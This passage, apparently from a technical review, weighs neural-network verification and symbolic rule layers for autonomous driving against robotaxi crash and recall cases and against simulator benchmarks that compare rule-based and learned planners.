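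| Images | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells probably do not reflect a fault in the networks. The car can brake at no more than about 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres a second. By the same formula, it is too close to stop in about 32% of the starting range, whatever the controller does. Akinwande and colleagues found an unsafe trajectory in 35% of the cells, and they mark a whole cell unsafe even if some of its states are safe.

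Verification takes a lot of computation even at this scale. The 1,043 GPU-hours correspond to more than six weeks on one processor. In the colour version, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unsettled cells, and it estimated that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. It also replaced the original distance estimator, which uses the attention mechanism found in transformers, with a simpler one. Within ten GPU-hours, the team could verify 120 cells with the simpler estimator (98,000 parameters) but only 10 with an attention-based estimator of the original size (1.73 million parameters). The larger one estimated distances more than twice as accurately, so the network that drives better was harder to verify.

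By Elluswamy's figures, a Tesla's seven cameras produce about 34,000 times as many pixels at each moment as this braking system receives, and Tesla's network also uses many seconds of history. The braking system also faces a single stationary obstacle and does not steer.

### Describing a pedestrian in pixels

The other obstacle is stating the property to be verified, and faster tools would not help with that. An engineer can write "distance below 20 metres" as an inequality, but nobody has a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, because clothing, posture, light, rain and whatever hides part of the person all change the pixels. Cai and colleagues describe the difficulty of turning "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead" into a precise mathematical statement.

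Verification usually avoids having to define a concept such as "pedestrian" by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled. The verifier then proves that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from the photograph in each pixel. The proof doesn't cover the same scene after the pedestrian takes one step to the left, because that changes many pixels by large amounts.

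Cai and colleagues instead use a generative network trained to produce the image a camera would record at a given distance. This makes the property precise, since the system must behave safely for every image the generator can produce. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety in the real world. For example, the proof does not cover a person in a dark coat at dusk if the generator cannot produce such an image.

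Akinwande and colleagues improved the generator by varying its images through a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. Earlier generators used random numbers with no clear meaning, so nobody could say which conditions a proof covered. The new generator also reproduces images better. On colour images held out from training, it scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, against 0.489 for the earlier generator.

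However, the only braking result that settles every cell used the older grayscale generator, which scored 0.449. The team notes that these older generators reproduce a scene's average brightness but lose its structure, so the complete proof covers images that resemble the camera's view rather poorly. The camera images were also simulated, and the team says no formal guarantee connects its image model to a real camera. Guan and colleagues list validating such learned models of the world among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

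Defenders of network verification can reply that the symbolic agent's proof has a similar gap, because it covers only what the agent does given its beliefs. The braking result covers more, from the image to the stopped car, with explicit assumptions. For that system, it is a better argument about collisions than a proof that takes the agent's beliefs as given would be. It is also harder to extend, since a generator that draws a junction with pedestrians, cyclists and turning lorries would be much larger than one that draws a road with a single obstacle.

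Another reply is to verify a learned planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. For the Tartu planner, an engineer could specify that the car must never accelerate towards an object closer than the car's stopping distance. Verifying this would resemble verifying ACAS Xu, but with hundreds of inputs instead of five. The engineer still could not write a rule specific to pedestrians, because the planner's input does not label them. The proof would also depend on perception detecting the object, as the symbolic agent's proof does.

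In both replies, someone still has to write an explicit rule over named facts. Developers use the rule as part of the specification before the car drives, so the car doesn't need a component that applies it on the road. Verification could therefore replace the symbolic layer as a decision-maker if the tools could handle the network. Developers would still have to formalise the traffic rules and deal with conflicts between them, since a network can't satisfy two incompatible properties any more than an agent can.

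Accepting weaker guarantees may allow larger networks to be verified sooner. The verification tools NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a statistical method that handles bigger networks and inputs but shows only that a property holds with a certain probability. This guarantee would be weaker than the model checker's, which is meant to cover every run, but it might be enough for a regulator who already accepts error rates for perception.

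Tesla and Wayve improve their systems by retraining the network, and a proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones. Developers would also have to repeat the verification for every release, whereas the proof behind a shield still holds after the network changes. The work published in 2025 and 2026 covers braking for one obstacle, cruise control, reading signs and steering a simulated race car, but not driving through traffic. Engineers could therefore use verification today for some parts of a driving system, but they could not base the safety argument for a whole end-to-end policy on it.

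## Can safety-relevant driving behaviour be confined to a discrete layer?

The value of a symbolic decision layer depends partly on whether explicit rules can cover much of the danger in driving. The claim that engineers can isolate the safety-relevant choices sounds right for a car stopped for a school bus but doubtful for one merging onto a busy motorway. Crash investigations and recall filings also help test this claim, because many describe what a car had detected before it did the wrong thing.

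### Choices that engineers can name

A driver in Texas who approaches a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and must then remain stopped. The rule depends on two facts and leaves a stationary car with two options, so it fits the notation of the junction agent:

□((B bus_stopped ∧ B signals_active) ⇒ ¬I proceed)

A car that has just hit something has two main options, staying where it is or pulling out of traffic. Deciding right of way takes more rules. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* includes one for junctions without traffic lights, where the car must give way to a vehicle from the right that is expected to enter the junction within five seconds or is less than ten metres from it.

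*Verifying autonomous systems* makes the fairly modest claim that this kind of separation can be "very useful for development, debugging, and analysis". That could be true even if most of the risk lies elsewhere. The safety argument for a symbolic layer also requires that choices inside the layer account for a good share of the harm, and that behaviour outside it be simple enough for engineers to cover with tests and control theory.

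### Negotiation in traffic

The five-second rule shows how a small change in speed can change a discrete fact. Suppose a vehicle from the right is 20 metres from the junction. At 3.9 metres a second it will arrive in 5.1 seconds, so the automated car may go first, but at 4.1 metres a second it will arrive in 4.9 seconds and the automated car must give way. The other driver can take the right of way by pressing the accelerator slightly and return it by lifting off. The automated car's own small changes of speed can also influence the other driver, and so alter the facts that its rules depend on.

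Merging depends on this even more. Suppose traffic is moving at 25 metres a second, two cars are 24 metres apart, and the rule for merging requires a gap of 35. A car that waits for a larger gap may still be waiting when the slip road ends. A human driver would match the speed of the traffic, move level with the gap and indicate. If the driver behind the gap then slows by 1 metre a second, the gap reaches 35 metres after 11 seconds, by which time the traffic has travelled 275 metres. The merging car's position and speed helped to widen the gap, and if it had crowded the lane, the same driver might have braked hard.

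A defender of the symbolic layer can add a third action, "ask for a gap", and leave the positioning to a trained controller. The layer would still govern the most dangerous moment, because it would forbid the car to cross the lane marking until the gap reached 35 metres. This works as long as waiting is safe, but at the end of the slip road the car has to stop beside fast traffic or accept a smaller gap than the rule allows. A rule for that choice needs the speeds and distances of several cars and a guess about how their drivers will react. Boss's formula for crossing traffic also used speeds and distances, but it took the other car's speed as given.

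Some supporters of explicit rules accept this limit. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* describes human-like driving as hard to capture in hand-written rules. Its fallback planner drives less like a person, which the paper presents as acceptable because the planner's main purpose is safety.

### Sorting failures by where the fault lay

A failure can arise in four places:

- **Wrong belief:** the software misrepresented the scene.
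- **Wrong choice:** it represented the scene well enough but selected the wrong option.
- **Wrong path:** it selected the right option and carried it out badly.
- **Missing rule:** nothing in the software covered the situation.

For each failure, one can ask whether the harm would still have occurred if a verified layer had made the decisions using the same estimates of the car's surroundings. It is easy to write the missing rule after a crash, so a rule should count only if a careful engineer would probably have included it beforehand, for instance because it is in the traffic code. The companies and agencies involved do not sort failures this way, so most of the answers below are inferences from short official accounts.

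### Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at 40 to 45 miles an hour and was roughly 100 metres away, about twice the distance it needed for a moderate stop. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her throughout but never predicted her path correctly.

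Two summaries of the investigation explain why the prediction failed. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system did not predict that she would cross because she was not at a crosswalk. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, each new label reset the tracking, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. A rule to give way to crossing pedestrians would have made no difference, because the software had not detected that a pedestrian was crossing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's own estimate, but it also suggests that the main fault was in perception and prediction.

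By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had calculated that a collision was imminent and that braking could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, and relied on the safety operator, who was looking down, to intervene. The car was travelling at 40 miles an hour, about 21 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 27 miles an hour instead of 39, with about half the energy.

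A verified layer that always braked when it believed a collision was imminent would therefore have reduced the harm, though perhaps not enough to save her life. But according to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking because it behaved erratically. If they had written that policy into a symbolic agent, a model checker could have confirmed that the agent followed it.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues cite the incident as a case where one mishandled interaction stalled a whole deployment programme.

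Cruise attributed the second movement to its software misclassifying the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. A verified layer with the same classification and the same rule would also have pulled over. A layer that forbade moving after any collision until a person had checked the scene would have prevented the dragging. It would also have left cars blocking traffic after every scraped bumper, so an engineer in 2023 might have rejected it. The choice between staying put and pulling over is discrete, as the separation claim requires, but the car chose wrongly because it had misclassified the collision.

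### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall of December 2025 is the best case for a symbolic layer among these failures. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had features to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. It classed the waiting car as a possible obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved to clear the way.

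These features had existed for some time without causing the problem, which appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo learned of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but of no collisions. It updated all 3,067 cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over getting out of the way.

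This is the same kind of conflict as the red light and the ambulance in the junction example. The beliefs "the bus's signals are active" and "I am in the way of a priority vehicle" can each be true or false, and the two rules conflict in one of the four combinations. A test drive before the August release would probably have missed the conflict, because the prediction software was not producing that combination. A model checker does not depend on the prediction software, so it would have found the conflict if someone had specified the school-bus rule. A careful engineer would have specified it, since it is in the law.

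Waymo does not disclose whether programmers wrote the priority order or a network learned it. If a network learned it, there was no program to check, but an explicit prohibition on the network's output could still have kept the car stationary.

The remedy did not end the violations, and a later incident had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

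A verified layer would have let the car proceed, because the prohibition depended on a belief that the answer removed. A stricter layer could keep the car stopped if its own cameras still showed a bus with its lights flashing. But that layer would also override correct answers, which would defeat the purpose of asking, since the software could not resolve the uncertainty itself.

The rule is also harder to write than the formula suggests. The NHTSA letter to Waymo describes the incident that led to the regulator's first inquiry, in which a car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and passed it. The formula does not include position, so it would also stop a car on the next street. A usable rule has to define which cars are approaching the bus, and that requires knowing the geometry of the junction.

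By December 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus passing violations by Waymo taxis. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still without the update, which Waymo finished installing on 17 November.

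In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the original conflict remained or whether, as in Austin, the cars acted on other mistakes.

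### Floodwater, cones and police officers

Waymo issued four more recalls between May and November 2026. The first followed an incident on 20 April, when an unoccupied car on a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as the car's potential to slow but not stop on such roads. The car had detected the hazard well enough, so the fault was a wrong choice or a missing rule. A layer that forbade entering such water would have kept the car out.

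Such a rule would create another risk, because a car that stops for every possible flood on a fast road may be hit from behind. As an interim remedy, Waymo avoided the decision by restricting where and when its cars operate in bad weather.

The second recall covered cars that entered construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported two groups of events with different causes. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs they did not recognise. This was a recognition failure, so a proof about how the cars choose actions would not have helped. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. A verified order of priorities would have prevented the first fault but not the second,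 and Waymo's wording leaves unclear which of them occurred.

The updated software was meant to recognise construction zones better and rank them above other hazards. Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites Waymo filings that list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none with a collision. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. On 19 November, it recalled its fleet of 4,488 cars but did not yet have a permanent remedy.

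Its other recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes a crash on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction seemed clear, the car drove in and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle. TecnoAndroid infers that the software had kept no memory of the signal.

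If so, the outcome with a verified layer depends on how its designers wrote the rule. "Do not enter while an officer is signalling stop" would have let the car go as soon as the officer disappeared from view, whereas "After a stop signal, do not enter until an officer signals go" would have kept it at the line. Drivers already understand an officer's signal in the second way, and model checkers are well suited to rules like this about the sequence of events. A symbolic layer would probably have prevented this crash, but only if its designers had recognised that a stop signal still applies after the officer is out of view.

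### Tesla's red lights and stop signs

The evidence about Tesla is harder to classify. On 9 October 2025, NHTSA announced an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reproduces a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists 58 reports of traffic violations, with 14 crashes and 23 people injured. In six of the crashes, the car ran a red light and hit another vehicle.

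Even a symbolic rule as simple as "do not enter on red" would have stopped these cars only if they had detected the light and its colour. Owners complained that the system failed to recognise signals and that it did not stop fully for red ones, so both detection and decision faults are possible. Tesla's network may also have no variable that represents the state of the light, in which case a symbolic layer would need a separate detector, which could also fail.

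The same uncertainty affects individual crashes. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data showed driver assistance was on when a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man in New Jersey. That does not establish whether the system missed the sign or detected it and drove on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends).

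NHTSA has two other Tesla matters open. One is an investigation, upgraded in March 2026 and now covering about 3.2 million vehicles, into whether the software recognises when glare or dust has reduced what the cameras can detect. If it doesn't, the car's estimate of its own perception would be wrong, which would defeat the principle of slowing down when confidence is low.

A petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incident reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. A speed limit is easy to write as a rule, but the car also has to determine whether the zone is active.

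### What the cases can and cannot establish

The table lists ten cases where a classification is possible or where the missing information is itself the finding.

| Case | Likely fault | Would a verified layer with the same beliefs have prevented the harm or violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Wrong belief, then a missing rule | No, but it might have reduced the impact speed |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Wrong belief | Only with a ban on moving after any collision |
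| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong choice, after a change in prediction | Yes |
| Waymo, school bus in Austin, January 2026 | Wrong belief, from a remote assistant | No |
| Waymo, ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Wrong belief | No |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Wrong choice or missing rule | Yes |
| Waymo, hidden police officer, May 2026 | Lost belief or missing rule | Only if the order stayed in force |
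| Waymo, cones near San Francisco, May 2026 | Wrong choice, wrong belief or both | Unclear |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tesla, red lights, inquiry opened in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

A verified layer would clearly have helped in two of the ten. Even in a random sample of failures, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and these ten are not a random sample. The Austin bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, so violations near school buses come to light more often than equally dangerous mistakes elsewhere. Tesla's drivers are supposed to catch the car's mistakes, and the ones they catch rarely reach an official report. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also point to redactions in the federal records.

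The number of cases depends on how one groups them. Waymo's construction-zone recall counts as two cases because its filing is detailed enough to divide, while 58 reports about Tesla count as one. Comparing companies would also require the distance each fleet drove, which matters for crash rates but does not help determine whether a fault began in a belief or a choice.

None of the failures in the table was mainly due to a wrong path, although such faults contributed to the 2007 collision between Skynet and Talos. None of these cars crashed during a contested merge. The argument from negotiation therefore rests on how traffic works and on simulated left turns. These failures neither confirm nor refute it, because the cars may handle merging well or their operators may keep them away from the hardest cases.

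### A short list of prohibitions

The symbolic layer's two clear successes are both prohibitions, against passing a bus and against driving into water. An intermediate position is that engineers can isolate a few such rules but not ordinary driving skill. The earlier example of a junction with twenty conditions fits this position, because three prohibitions settled most of the combinations. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also describe the requirements that learned drivers violate as simple physical conditions on how the car may move.

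Their own guard is less separate from the network than this suggests. Its limit for a red light depends on how confident the system is that the light is red, so an uncertain detection only partly restricts the car. The guard also narrows the corridor it checks for obstacles when the network is planning a way round one, because it might otherwise block the manoeuvre indefinitely. In both cases, a learned estimate determines how strictly an explicit rule applies. A guard without these adjustments would be easier to verify, but it would stop the car more often.

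Prohibitions are easiest to isolate when they depend on few facts and the car can obey them by staying where it is. The school-bus rule meets both conditions reasonably well, and so does a red light for a car that has already stopped. A rule against entering closed lanes does not help much once the car is among the cones, because stopping there may block workers or other traffic. Waymo has applied a simpler prohibition to freeways by keeping its cars off them altogether.

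The facts a rule depends on can also be hard to list in advance. Rivers reports that police in California were driving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, a tactic known as a rolling roadblock, when a Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly used the shoulder. A programmer could easily write "do not enter a closed lane" and define closure by signs and cones, but under that definition the lanes behind the police cars were open.

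## Do learned policies drive better than explicit rules?

A rule that defined closed lanes by signs and cones would have failed at the rolling roadblock, but Waymo's car failed there too. To test whether learned policies drive better, researchers need to compare systems that face the same situations and differ only in how they decide. Simulators allow this to some extent, but on the road, Waymo's and Tesla's cars also differ in their sensors, streets and supervision.

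### The planner that won nuPlan

The best-known comparison uses nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each 15-second test starts from a real situation. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact position of every road user, so it cannot fail by overlooking someone. In the non-reactive version, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the reactive version, they adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. The score, from 0 to 100, rewards progress, comfort and keeping a safe margin, and usually drops to 0 if the tested car causes a collision or leaves the road.

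Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 of these situations, a set now called Val14. One was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired gap. The exponent δ controls how soon the car eases off as it nears its target speed. With a = 1 m/s², a target of 15 m/s, δ = 4 and a desired gap of 12 metres, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 0.64 m/s² at a gap of 30 metres and slows gently at a gap of 12 metres.

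The team's own planner, PDM-Closed, also contains no learned parts. It applies the formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, which gives 15 possible paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming every other road user keeps its current speed and direction. It then follows the path with the highest score. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes.

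The table also includes an open-loop score, which measures how closely a planner predicts the path of the human driver.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |

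The two planners that predicted human driving most accurately were among the worst at controlling the car. One of them, PDM-Open, is a small network that receives only the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent motion. It predicted human paths better than any other planner, even though it had no information about other vehicles. When it controlled the car, its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

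PDM-Closed had an advantage because its scoring formula closely resembles nuPlan's, so it was partly optimising the test result directly. Its inability to change lanes had little effect on these routes but would matter in a city. The simulated traffic was also unrealistic. Non-reactive vehicles drive too aggressively because they ignore the car, and Dauner and colleagues considered the reactive ones too passive. The result refutes the common claim that rules cannot handle varied traffic, but it does not show that PDM-Closed would drive well with real perception.

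### Which planners have passed it

Several newer planners score higher than PDM-Closed on Val14, but most of them include rules. The scores in the next table come from comparisons in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), except those for Flow Planner, which come from *G2DP* (2026). Diffusion Planner, Flow Planner and FlowDrive are networks that start with random numbers and turn them, in several steps, into a path.

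| Planner | What determines the final path | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Network | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| Flow Planner | Network | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| FlowDrive | Network | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Network trained by trial and error | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Gigaflow | Network trained against copies of itself | – | 93.8 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Network and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |
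| FlowDrive with path selection | Network and rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Rules that choose between FlowDrive's path and PDM-Closed's | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Gigaflow is the only purely learned planner in the table that beats PDM-Closed, and it was not trained on any nuPlan data. However, its code is not public, and when Sisask and colleagues trained a planner in a similar way, their planner fell well short of Gigaflow's results on other benchmarks. In the non-reactive test, no purely learned planner in the table reaches PDM-Closed's score.

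On Test14-hard, a smaller set of difficult situations, Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed by 76.0 to 65.1 in the non-reactive version and loses by 69.2 to 75.2 in the reactive one. Look points out that the designers of this set chose situations that are hard for PDM-Closed. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), which aims to improve how sampled paths are turned into the path the car drives, averages 85.6 over six versions of nuPlan, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports the best results among learned planners on five of the six, but that ranking does not show whether it beats rule-based planners. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves out planners that rely heavily on rules to correct their paths, because it is hard to tell how much of their score comes from the network. That is sensible for research on training, but it removes the comparison that matters here.

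If the long-tail argument is right, networks should do better in unusual situations. interPlan, an extension of nuPlan, tests this with problems such as crashed cars, construction zones and pedestrians who cross unexpectedly. In Le Large and colleagues' comparison, Diffusion Planner scores 24.7, the old IDM formula 31.2, FlowDrive 37.0 and PDM-Closed 41.2. FlowDrive with path selection reaches 44.1 and Mosaic 54.1. These scores come from only 80 situations, so a few collisions can change them noticeably. They also can't be compared across papers, since *G2DP* and *GRID-Planner* both report 52.9 for Diffusion Planner on interPlan.

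Hand-written planners have also improved since 2023. According to *RAD-LAD* (2026), results on long-tail tests partly reflect the limits of PDM-Closed's fixed-route design. The paper presents a rule-based planner that can replan its route and reports that it scores significantly higher than both PDM-Closed and recent planners that extend PDM-Closed with learning.

Mosaic, the highest-scoring planner in the table, lets both kinds of planner propose a path. A shared check discards any path that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, and a formula picks the better of the remaining paths. If neither passes, the car brakes hard. In the 1,118 situations, FlowDrive and PDM-Closed each caused 25 collisions with their own built-in checks, while Mosaic caused 16. The team attributes ten of those 16 to faults in the benchmark, such as cars that start a test just before an unavoidable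 crash. The two planners fail in different places. In the interPlan situations with crashed cars, each scores 0 alone, while the combination scores 29.8.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the rule-based planner PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its paths score zero, and then a learned policy takes over. This reverses the Simplex arrangement, in which the simple controller is the fallback. It makes sense for performance, because rules are dependable in routine traffic but can leave the car stuck. However, it also puts the least predictable component in control in the hardest situations.

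### Familiar and unfamiliar scenes

nuPlan gives planners the true positions of everything around them, so it cannot test end-to-end policies that drive from camera images. Researchers often test those in CARLA, on a benchmark called Bench2Drive. The leading agents come close to the best hand-written driver there. TransFuser v6 has a driving score of 94.5, against 97.0 for PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that reads the simulator's true state.

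Agents usually train on the same kinds of scenario that Bench2Drive tests, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures this with the 100 pairs of routes that the KAUST team used to test its guard. Each unfamiliar route copies the starting positions and traffic of a standard CARLA scenario and changes one thing, so any drop in the score within a pair is due to that change. For example, an animal might replace a pedestrian, a parked car might stand sideways, or a construction site might have no cones. Some changes should make no difference, such as a construction site in a lane the car isn't using.

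The main score is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate. The driving score measures progress along the route, reduced for each infraction. The success rate is the percentage of routes the agent completes without an infraction.

score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

In the unfamiliar scenes, TransFuser v6 has a driving score of 79.5 and a success rate of 70.7%, with a harmonic mean of 74.8. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent cannot make up for frequent failures with fast progress.

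Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, whose scores fell by 16.3% on average. For the four strongest, the drop was 7.2% when the car only had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar, 33.6% when it had to steer around an obstacle, and 53.6% when it had to do something rare in training, such as wait because the whole road was blocked.

The BridgeDrive and TransFuser v6 scores in this table come from the public leaderboard as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues recorded it in July 2026. BridgeDrive's familiar-scene score is calculated from its reported drop.

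| Agent | Input | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite, extended (rules) | True state | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |
| BridgeDrive (learned) | Sensors | About 93 | 78.3 | 16.1% |
| TransFuser v6 (learned) | Sensors | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% |
| TransFuser++ (learned) | Sensors | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 (learned) | True state | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |

BridgeDrive was the best learned agent on that list without a guard. The KAUST guard raised TransFuser v6 to 80.6. The rule-based expert scores 16 points higher than BridgeDrive, but it doesn't have to detect pedestrians in images, so its lead could come entirely from better information.

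PlanT 2.0 is evidence that learned policies do not drive better than explicit rules. This learned planner is given the true state, including the exact position of every object, yet in unfamiliar scenes it scores lower than TransFuser++, which has to rely on sensors. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes when it detected cones, not when something blocked the lane. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. Better cameras would not correct these faults, because they lie in the planner's decisions.

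The expert had another advantage, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite to handle the new scenes and used it to check that each one was solvable. Learned agents were not allowed to train on those scenes. The expert's 94.6 therefore measures how well rules work once programmers know which situations to expect, while the learned agents' scores measure how well they handle unfamiliar ones. The original PDM-Lite, written without knowledge of the new scenes, would be a fairer comparison.

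### Replacing only the planner

Look's experiment comes closer to isolating the decision. He left the perception of UniAD, the 2023 end-to-end network with named intermediate outputs, unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. These had no detailed map and relied on UniAD's detected objects, its forecasts of their motion and its estimate of where the road was, so they also missed any car that UniAD missed.

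He tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and adds other cars. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher and seven lower, though only six of the gains and two of the losses were clearly larger than chance variation. The best planner scored 41.8. It searches for a path the car can physically drive around stationary obstacles, then adjusts the path and speed to reduce a total penalty.

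UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes the crash to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, which leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault.

The textbook planner did best when the other car was standing still or approaching in the same lane. It gained nothing when the other car steered into it, because UniAD did not predict the turn. It also starts more slowly, but this caution explains only part of its advantage in avoiding crashes, which was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds.

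UniAD is an old model for this field, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. WA-JEPA's perception is different, so that score does not show whether its planner is better. HUGSIM also inserts no pedestrians or cyclists and does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which benefits a planner that goes around obstacles.

These textbook planners, like PDM-Closed, are hand-written programs but not symbolic decision layers. They compare paths by score, and can stop the car without first deriving the statement "the light is red". Their success shows that explicit programs can compete with networks when both receive the same description of the scene. This supports the performance claim only indirectly, because a layer that chooses between "wait" and "enter" would restrict the car in ways these planners do not.

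### Crash rates on public roads

Researchers can repeat simulated collisions, but real crashes are what matter. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same places. This is strong evidence that Waymo's whole system is safer than an average human driver under those conditions. It is little help in comparing learned decisions with explicit ones, because the validation layer, which includes rules, can reject the network's paths, and because the mileage covers many software versions.

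A comparison with Tesla's robotaxis might seem to test the value of that layer, because Tesla has not described any separate check on its network's path. However, the services differ in other ways. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes how both began in Austin, Texas, in 2025:

| Difference | Waymo | Tesla | Possible effect on crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | One system may detect people the other misses |
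| Operating area | Fixed area, expanded in stages | Limited fleet in a defined area | Easier streets produce fewer crashes |
| Person in the car | No safety driver | Safety driver in the passenger seat at launch | An employee may prevent a crash |
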